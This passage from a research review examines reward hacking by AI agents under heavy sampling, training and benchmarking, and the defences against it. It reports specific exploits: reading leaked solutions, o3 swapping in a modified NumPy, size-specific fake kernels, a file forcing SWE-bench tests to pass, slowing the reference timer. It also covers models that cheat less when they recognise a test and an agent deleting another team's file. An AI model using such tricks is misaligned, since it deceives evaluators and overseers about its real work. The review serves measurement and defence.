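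In one attempt at a text-retrieval task, the second model, acting as the selector, chose a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code, reasoning that the expected answer was probably there. Over the next turns it chose commands that downloaded the code and read the solution. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a selector that rates only progress can favour shortcuts when a task is ambiguous, though they saw this only once in 1,870 passing attempts that used selection.

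Two other features of the experiment could have kept the number low. Selection cut the average attempt from about 65 or 70 turns to between 34 and 41, so the agent had less time to find a loophole. The model that checked for hacks was also a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two selectors, so it might have missed shortcuts that this selector mistook for progress.

### Harder tasks and longer sessions

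Longer searches go mostly to tasks that the system has so far failed to solve, so it matters whether models cheat more often on hard tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested this with three puzzles, each at five levels of difficulty. As the difficulty increased, the guesses allowed in Wordle, a word-guessing game, fell from six to two, the disks in the Tower of Hanoi rose from three to seven, and the board in a sliding-tile puzzle was shuffled more. The model could always cheat by reading a file with the solution or by using a bug that the researchers had planted in the game's code. Across most of the five models and three games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

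This matters for the earlier example of easy and hard problems, which assumed that a sample is an exploit with probability 0.001 on both. If the probability on the hard problems were 0.01, the exploit share after 100 samples per problem would be 39% rather than 9%.

Models cheated less as the researchers made the solution to Wordle harder to get, first by moving it into deeper folders and finally by encrypting it. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, cheated every time when the prompt gave the file's location and never when they had to look for it.

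More time can partly offset that difficulty. When models played ten games in a row and could remember the earlier ones, three of them often played several games before they first cheated. A one-game test would have missed many of these cases.

### Training instead of sampling

Training against a faulty evaluator can do more harm than sampling, because it changes the model that writes the candidates. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The evaluator checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was an exploit. They first trained the model on examples, of which 30% were correct, 30% were exploits and 40% were answers that the evaluator rejects. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning,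 the evaluator accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If a model produces correct answers and exploits equally often, sampling until the evaluator accepts an answer would return an exploit half the time, whatever the budget. In training, each rewarded exploit makes further exploits more likely, so their share can grow, though it doesn't always. In a simplified simulation, correctness rose throughout when exploits were 10% of the accepted answers at the start, and fell throughout when they were 50%. A better evaluator can also prevent the rise in exploits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with evaluators that credit an answer for each criterion it meets. With a weak evaluator, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't actually meet started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.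 With a stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions, with no upward trend.

### Why the results disagree

The four search experiments differ in much more than the number of candidates.

| System | What chooses the winner | Amounts of search compared | What counts as exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large programs | Visible tests, except under Linear | Successive steps of a run | Any gap between visible and held-out tests |
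| Code optimisation | The visible score | 10 and 100 steps | A visible gain without a real one |
| Robot control | A simulator with deliberate errors | 1 to 75 candidates per decision | A predicted gain that the exact simulator or the outcome doesn't confirm |
| Typed commands | A second language model | 1, 4 and 8 candidates per turn | Cheating, in the view of a judging model |

The differences in the last column alone could explain much of the disagreement. An unfinished database that passes its visible tests adds to the gap in SpecBench, but the judge of the typed commands would not have called it cheating. SpecBench's results might have been much closer to the 17 cases in 2,300 if it had counted only deliberate exploits, which were rare there too. Some of the other 2,283 attempts may also have passed the benchmark's tests with incomplete work, but that study did not look for this.

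The method of choosing among samples probably matters too. Selecting by a visible score favors an exploit as much as a real improvement, and often more, whereas a model that reads the proposed action can reject the exploit. The robot study is an intermediate case, because its evaluator was wrong about some movements and right about most. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value statistics to work out when best-of-n keeps improving and when it ends in reward hacking, and its experiments include datasets of both kinds. Its analysis agrees with the earlier result that only the very top of the score range matters when *n* is large. Two systems whose evaluators are equally accurate overall could therefore respond to more search in opposite ways.

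Feedback and search length both gave the coding agents more opportunity to develop exploits. They could build on an exploit for dozens of steps, while the robot's 75 candidates were independent and the second model chose from at most eight at a time. But the command-typing agents also kept the results of earlier turns, and the second model read between 160 and 300 candidates over a whole attempt, so a small amount of search doesn't fully explain their low rate of exploits. Two of the studies changed the selector but kept the tasks the same. The robot study compared faulty simulators with an exact one, and Bhandari and colleagues compared two language models, with seven hacks under one and six under the other. But none of the four studies compared a numerical score with a model that reads the candidates, using the same tasks and the same definition of an exploit, so we don't know how much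 that difference contributes.

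## How often exploits occur in practice and what reduces them

Controlled experiments can show why exploits occur, but the exploit rates they measure may not carry over to systems in ordinary use. Audits of competitions, published proofs and benchmarks have found anything from no exploits among 438 proofs to exploits in 30% of attempts at speeding up code. Much of this range arises because some auditors counted all attempts, some counted only those that passed, and others counted the tasks on which a deliberate attacker could cheat.

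### GPU programming competitions

Three competitions to write fast GPU kernels for AMD hardware received 182,798 submissions from people and AI agents over 32 days. They ran on KernelBot, a platform with public evaluation code. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report exploits ranging from manipulated timers to speeds that the hardware can't reach. They built a three-layer defence called KernelGuard.

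Static rules search a program's text for suspicious patterns without running it. Experts wrote the first such rules. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives typical examples from another system, which rejects a candidate if it contains no GPU kernel, leaves the whole calculation to a library, or overwrites its own input. Such rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they only catch tricks that someone has already described.

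The hardware-limit check rejects impossibly short running times, as in the earlier calculation for matrix multiplication. KernelGuard sets its limits conservatively, so an exploit with a plausible speed passes this check. The third layer is a language model that uses tools to look for cheating. When the model is highly confident in a finding, it becomes a new static rule, so the expensive model needs to detect each trick only once.

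Before KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacked. Afterwards, the count was 152 of 40,998 (0.37%). The fall is far too large to be chance, but it may overstate the improvement. If a fraction *h* of submissions are exploits and the detector finds a fraction *r* of them, then the measured rate, ignoring false alarms, is

$$m = h\,r.$$

Suppose that 5% of the earlier submissions were exploits and the detector found 69% of them, for a measured rate of 3.45%. If 2% of the later submissions were exploits and the detector found only 18.5% of them, the measured rate would be 0.37%. The measured rate would have fallen by 89%, but the true rate by only 60%. A fall in *r* would not be surprising, because a participant whose exploit KernelGuard rejects can try others until one gets through.

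The count also depends on the detector's settings. SinatrasC's *KernelGuard* has a default profile and a strict one that finds more suspicious code, and users can change the score thresholds and how duplicates are treated. Duplicates matter because one agent can submit the same trick hundreds of times. False alarms make up a larger share of the count when exploits are rare. If the detector wrongly flagged one honest submission in a thousand, false alarms would account for about 41 of the 152 later cases.

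A more reliable comparison would have experts label a random sample of submissions from each period without knowing the date or KernelGuard's verdict. A thousand submissions from each period would be enough to distinguish an exploit rate of 5% from one of 2%. This would still only measure the rate per submission, and even a low rate could matter because competitions reward the fastest submissions. The 152 later exploits could have filled a whole leaderboard if they had been accepted with top times.

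### Published proofs

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited the proofs that developers of AI theorem provers have released. The audit tool lists the axioms behind each theorem, searches the proof for banned tactics, tests the negated statement, and scores how closely the formal statement matches the original problem. Testing the negation can expose contradictory assumptions, because both a theorem and its negation follow from a contradiction.

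The axiom check covered 438 proofs of miniF2F problems from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None of the 635 proofs contained a placeholder or an unexpected axiom. A stricter rule also rejects proofs that depend on Lean's compiler being correct. All the DeepSeek proofs passed under this rule, but 11 of the Kimina proofs failed because they used `native_decide`, a tactic that accepts the result of compiled code.

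The audit found no such exploit in 438 proofs, which by the rule of three suggests a rate below about 0.7% for similar proofs. This is good news about heavy sampling, since DeepSeek drew up to 8,192 samples per test problem. The result is slightly puzzling, however, because Lean users had found `apply?` in one of DeepSeek's released solutions to a validation problem. DeepSeek may have replaced that file, or the audit may not have counted the theorem that Lean dropped.

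The statements were less reliable than the proofs. The alignment score flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek statements from the test set as mismatched, within 1.2 percentage points of the rate in an earlier study that used expert labels. Similar rates don't show that the score flags the right statements, since two methods could each flag 15% and agree on none of them. A mismatch can also make a problem harder, so the 15.2% can't be read as the share of exploits.

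Yang and colleagues could not audit the proofs of a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, because the released files contained only the benchmark's problem statements, with placeholders instead of proofs.

### Code optimisation and contest problems

GSO, a code optimisation benchmark, tests whether AI agents can make real software run faster. A patch succeeds if it passes correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. To look for exploits, GSO gave GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a list of criteria, and took the majority of several verdicts. This method had been tuned by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand.

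By this measure, an average of 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, and the rate fell to between 1% and 5% under the 95% speed requirement. Selecting for speed therefore removed most of the hacks, the opposite of what happened with Sakana AI's system. GSO measures speed on varied workloads and compares it with an expert's result, and most of the hacks were too crude to match the expert's speed on those workloads. The remaining hacks still affected the rankings, and OpenAI's o3 fell from second place to sixth after the developers excluded them.

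In one hack, o3 added a file that Python runs automatically on starting. The file made the GSO benchmark load a different installation of the numerical library NumPy, with modified functions, so the benchmark never timed the code that o3 was supposed to improve. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up the selection of rows from a table, which is much faster when the row numbers are consecutive. Its code checked only the first, middle and last numbers. The list (0, 1, 2, 7, 4) passes this check, so the program returns row 3 in place of row 7. GSO's developers count this as a hack, but it is harder to classify than the first case because a careless programmer might have written the same code.

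*EvilGenie* separates clear cases from doubtful ones more carefully. It uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, and the researchers reviewed every submission that any of their automatic methods flagged. On the 145 problems with sound tests, they found five clear hacks in 435 runs: one by Codex, three by Claude Code and one by Google's Gemini CLI. On the nine problems with faulty or arbitrary tests, they found nine hacks in 27 runs.

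One of the nine problems asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. For the input 1, any pair (n, 1) is correct if n is a positive whole number, but the evaluator accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass this test without copying the expected answer. As with the unsolvable problems in the earlier table, nearly every pass that sampling finds will be an exploit, even if the model rarely exploits evaluators on other problems.

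Claude Code also submitted many heuristic solutions, such as programs that solve small inputs correctly and always return 0 for large ones. Of its 145 programs for the sound problems, 70 passed the visible tests. One of those was a clear hack and six were heuristics, so exploits made up 1.4% of the passing programs, or 10% if heuristics are included.

### GPU kernels under stricter tests

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write five GPU kernels for each KernelBench problem and kept the fastest correct one. Under the usual evaluation, the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged a speedup of 1.43x over PyTorch. Under their revised evaluation, its average fell to 0.88x, which is slower than PyTorch.

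Most of the fall in measured speedup comes from a difference in precision settings, not from exploits. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have special units that multiply matrices of 32-bit numbers much faster at slightly lower precision, but KernelBench's reference doesn't use them. A candidate that switches them on appears much faster even if its code is no better. On the second level of problems, switching them on for the reference too lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85x.

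The hidden tests mattered more for the single operations of the first level, where they alone lowered the speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x. KernelBench's inputs for these tasks are random numbers between 0 and 1. One task is to replace negative numbers with zero, which leaves such inputs unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returns the input array as it is if it has the exact size of the test array, and otherwise runs a correct GPU kernel. Its measured speedup was 374x. Among about 100 problems, one result of 374x in place of 1x raises the geometric mean by 6%.

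The hidden tests repeat each check with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model produced a kernel that passed the usual test but failed a hidden one. Some of these failures were numerical errors rather than exploits, such as a variance formula that loses precision when inputs are large.

Zhang and colleagues then used two language models to check the 453 kernels that were still faster than the reference. Both models flagged six of them, and a manual review found that four were real hacks. The hack rate was therefore at least 0.9%, since this count leaves out any hacks that only one model flagged.

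Another approach is to vary the input size. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AMD benchmark with 214 tasks that tests a kernel on every input shape configured for its task. One example task has five shapes, from 32 by 128 to 512 by 4096. Testing several shapes can catch a kernel that works for only one size. But the harness copies the task's scripts, including the list of shapes, into the agent's workspace. An agent could write special code for the listed shapes, so passing the tests doesn't show that the kernel works on an unseen shape.

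AgentKernelArena's scores have no upper limit, so one false speedup can outweigh many honest results. Each task earns 20 points for compiling, 100 for correctness and 100 times the speedup. An honest kernel with a speedup of 1.5x scores 270 points, while an undetected exploit with a speedup of 100x would score 10,120, about 37 times as much.

### Benchmarks under deliberate attack

Other auditors ask an AI agent to cheat and record which evaluators it can exploit. This measures how many evaluators have loopholes, not how often models use them in ordinary work.

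*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three frontier models tried to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the evaluators' code. They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. A language model separated hacks from real solutions, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 49 of the hacked tasks by hand. Many tasks could be exploited in several unrelated ways. In one that required a virtual display with three resolutions, agents installed fake packages, started a fake process, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the expected text.

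BenchJack is an auditing system that can also read the evaluator. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found 219 flaws. On nine of them, it built an exploit that scored nearly perfectly without solving any tasks. SWE-bench, for example, restores its own test files before testing a patch, but keeps any new files that the patch adds. BenchJack added a nine-line file that the testing tool loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass.

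BenchJack's exploits show what a search could find, so its nearly perfect score doesn't mean that existing leaderboard results are mostly false. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or a whole benchmark. Flaws that affect a whole benchmark are especially dangerous for evolutionary search, because one discovery can be reused on every task.

### Newer models

In December 2026 several news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals, based on the Frontier Hazard Tracker from the AI safety company Gray Swan. The tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами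 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

The tracker measures how often an agent cheats in one run, without drawing many candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one. A low rate makes *e* smaller, which helps with heavy sampling but doesn't remove the problem. If every sample had an independent 0.8% chance of being an exploit, 100 samples would contain at least one 55% of the time. The test also covers behaviour that has little to do with evaluators. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a file that another team was using. The test leaves out accidental false positives, which were the main problem on HumanEval and SWE-bench.

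Other tests are less reassuring. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks in a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, in which agents use tools over several steps, the exploit rates of 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

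The newest models may also behave better because they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited a known flaw in an ordinary programming task. peralice stresses that these experiments were quick and tentative. But a public benchmark may underestimate how often models cheat on work that doesn't look like a test, which is usually what someone running thousands of samples wants to know.

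### Comparing the remedies

A more honest model is one way to reduce exploits. The others change the evaluator or the way the system selects a winner.

| Remedy | Gaps it can close | Gaps it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Stored answers and thin coverage | Attacks on the harness, wrongly stated tasks |
| Randomised inputs | Stored answers and results saved from earlier runs | Rare inputs, constant outputs, false timing |
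| Second independent evaluator | Faults in one harness or checker | Faults that both share |
| Manual review of top scores | Any exploit that a reviewer recognises | Subtle errors, exploits with ordinary scores |
| Fewer samples | None, but the search finds fewer | All of them |
| Discounting extreme scores | None, but rare top-scoring exploits win less often | Common exploits, exploits with ordinary scores |
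| Formally verified GPU kernels | Wrong outputs on any input that the specification covers | False timing, a wrong specification |

Held-out tests have the most evidence behind them. They exposed the false positives on HumanEval, the table that replaced a C compiler, and GPT-5.5's 374x speedup. They are worse at identifying cheating. In *EvilGenie*, six of Claude Code's programs for the sound problems failed only the held-out tests, and two of those six were honest mistakes. The three shortcuts mentioned earlier passed both sets of tests. A language model that read the code found nearly all the clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection very little.

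Held-out tests also lose their independence if the search uses their results. Suppose 1% of samples are correct and 5% are exploits, and held-out tests reject nine out of ten exploits. If the system keeps sampling until a candidate passes both sets of tests, the share of accepted candidates that are exploits falls from 83% to 33%. More sampling does not lower it further, because the held-out tests are now part of the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which a model learns which hidden tests it failed and adjusts its program to pass them without fixing the underlying error.

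Randomised inputs catch an exploit only if they vary in a way that makes it fail. KernelBench's inputs were random but all positive. Testing other shapes would not have caught the 374x program either, because it runs correct code for them. For Claude's row selection, a random list will hardly ever have the right first, middle and last numbers with an error in between, so a tester has to construct one. Fresh inputs are more reliable against candidates that save a result from one run and return it in the next. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a GPU benchmark, uses random inputs in its correctness trials for this reason, and clears the GPU's cache before every timed run.

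If a task's correct output is the same for every input, varying the test inputs cannot catch a program that returns that output without doing the computation. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench problems where the answer is always zero, and removed them.

A second evaluator can catch faults in the first if it works differently. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) remeasured every claimed speedup in an isolated process. But the second evaluator can also be wrong, so someone has to investigate when the two disagree. One of the researchers' own timers paused between trials, which let the GPU's clock slow down, and they retracted a real speedup because of it.

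#### Reviewing the winners

Manual review works well with best-of-*n* because the exploits that score highest are the ones selected for review. If exploits outscore all real solutions and the reviewer works down from the top, the reviewer must reject an average of *n* times *e* exploits before reaching a real solution, where *e* is the probability that a sample is an exploit. With *e* = 0.001, that is one exploit for 1,000 samples and 1,000 exploits for a million. Many of those 1,000 may use the same trick, and if they do, one new rule can reject them together, as in KernelGuard.

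Developers at Wafer, a company that works on GPU code, found an exploit in a kernel that had passed all the automatic checks. They noticed it only because a number looked wrong. The kernel requested more shared memory than the GPU hardware allows, and its output could change from run to run. The existing checks ran each kernel several times to compare timings but discarded the outputs, so the developers added a check that compares the outputs too.

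This method catches only exploits whose scores look suspicious, so it would miss a false speedup of 1.3x or a program that passes all its tests by exploiting a loophole. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists one recent GPU system that combines an automatic detector, strict audits, and review by people and AI, which suggests that its developers don't trust any one of these alone.

#### Sampling less or selecting less strictly

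Drawing fewer samples takes no extra work and helps even against unknown exploits, but it also gives up real solutions. After Zhong and colleagues repaired the evaluators of 77 Terminal Bench tasks, 17% of single attempts to cheat succeeded. With three attempts per task, at least one succeeded on 30% of the tasks. That share would be 42% if every task were equally easy to cheat on, so the remaining loopholes are concentrated in some of the tasks.

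A system can also draw many samples without always choosing the one with the highest score. In the earlier example, where one sample in a thousand is a top-scoring exploit, best-of-n with 1,000 samples returns an exploit 63% of the time. If the system instead picks at random from the top ten, on average about one of those ten is an exploit, so it returns an exploit about 10% of the time. However, if real scores are normally distributed, the average gain over a random sample is nearly a fifth lower than with best-of-n.

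With 10,000 samples, however, there are about ten exploits, and a random pick from the top ten is an exploit 87% of the time. To keep the risk at 10%, the system has to pick from the top hundred. In general, if it picks from the best fraction *q* of the samples and *e* is smaller than *q*, the chance of returning an exploit is about

$$\frac{e}{q}$$

for any number of samples. The gain from sampling then levels off too, since the system always picks from the same top fraction. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, described earlier, has a similar pattern of limited gains and limited losses. In the robot experiment, too, choosing less strictly helped with one faulty simulator. There is little comparable evidence for code or GPU kernels. The method also needs *e* to be small. If 5% of samples are top-scoring exploits, the best 1% will contain almost nothing else.

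#### Verified GPU kernels

In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) call testing "hopelessly inadequate" for GPU kernels because KernelBench's tests reject some correct kernels and accept some faulty ones. They argue that AI-written kernels should come with proofs. They used Kuiper, a framework for verified GPU programming, to produce verified kernels for all 100 tasks in KernelBench's first level. AI agents wrote almost all of the code.

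A proof can cover every input the specification allows, so an identity function that works only for positive numbers would fail verification, as would a kernel that leaves part of its output unwritten. This is a much stronger guarantee than any number of tests, but it covers only correctness, so a faulty timer can still record a false speedup for a correct kernel. The specification also has to describe the intended task. If the specification of a badly designed task reduces to "return zero", a kernel that returns zero will have a valid proof. The 100 tasks are single operations, so they don't show how much work it would take to verify a whole neural network.

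### Patching one exploit at a time

Most developers respond to an exploit by fixing the gap it used, but BenchJack's results show that this often isn't enough. After one round of patches, the original exploits almost always failed. But when BenchJack searched again, only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. In benchmarks like these, the agent's code can still reach the environment in which the evaluator runs, so blocking one file or function leaves many others to exploit.

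Even a sensible patch can miss a similar exploit. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* keeps the reference's output in memory until it has checked the candidate, so the candidate can't receive that memory block. But the reference may also have freed an intermediate array with the same numbers, as in the triangular-matrix task, and this safeguard doesn't protect that copy.

The benefit of patching depends on the search. Suppose an evaluator has three loopholes, which a single sample exploits with probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and the developers find and close the most commonly exploited one first. The last column assumes that 1% of samples are correct.

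| Loopholes still open | At least one exploit in 10 samples | At least one exploit in 1,000 samples | Exploit share when sampling until a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 69% | 100% | 92% |
| The two rarer ones | 10% | over 99.9% | 52% |
| The rarest | 1% | 63% | 9% |

If exploits get the top score and the system keeps the best of 1,000 samples, the first patch to the evaluator makes almost no difference, but it is very useful when someone draws only ten samples or stops at the first pass. The main argument for patching is that each patch removes an easy exploit, so the next one takes more samples to find and real solutions may turn up first.

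Zhong and colleagues set up a loop in which one AI agent attacks an evaluator, a second repairs it, and a third step checks that honest solutions still pass. The attacker could read the evaluator's code, and repairs were also applied to other tasks that shared that code. Before the repairs, 62% of attacks based on publicly known KernelBench exploits succeeded, as did 76% of attacks that a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, devised without hints. By the eighth round, no attacks of either kind succeeded. On the four benchmarks with better isolation, three rounds of BenchJack's patching reduced the share of hackable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

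Zero successes in 49 attacks without hints is limited evidence, because a success rate of up to about 6% per attempt would be compatible with it. An attack also counted as a success only if it reached a speedup of at least 12x, which excludes exploits with smaller speedups. The attacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. One of them produced a measured speedup of 93,862x by slowing down the reference instead of speeding up the candidate. None of 49 attempts without access to the evaluator's code found this exploit, but a much longer search might.

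A loop of attacks and repairs can also stop too early. In one version, the attacker couldn't read the evaluator, and repairs made for one task weren't applied to others. The attacker stopped finding new exploits after two rounds, but 52% of the attacks based on known exploits still worked. Claude Opus 4.7, attacking without hints, succeeded as often as it had before the repairs.

Repairs may also reject honest work. On KernelBench, the third step tested only the reference solution, which doesn't use the standard method for loading custom GPU code. The repairs blocked that method, and the final evaluator rejected every honest kernel. After five rounds, relaxing the repairs to accept honest kernels also allowed 61% of the attacks without hints to succeed again. By the eighth round, the relaxed evaluator blocked all the attacks and accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts. On Terminal Bench,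 another AI agent checked each repair by trying to solve the task, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%.

Some loopholes can't be closed by changing the evaluator's code. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the developers would have to rebuild the environment to tell the two apart.
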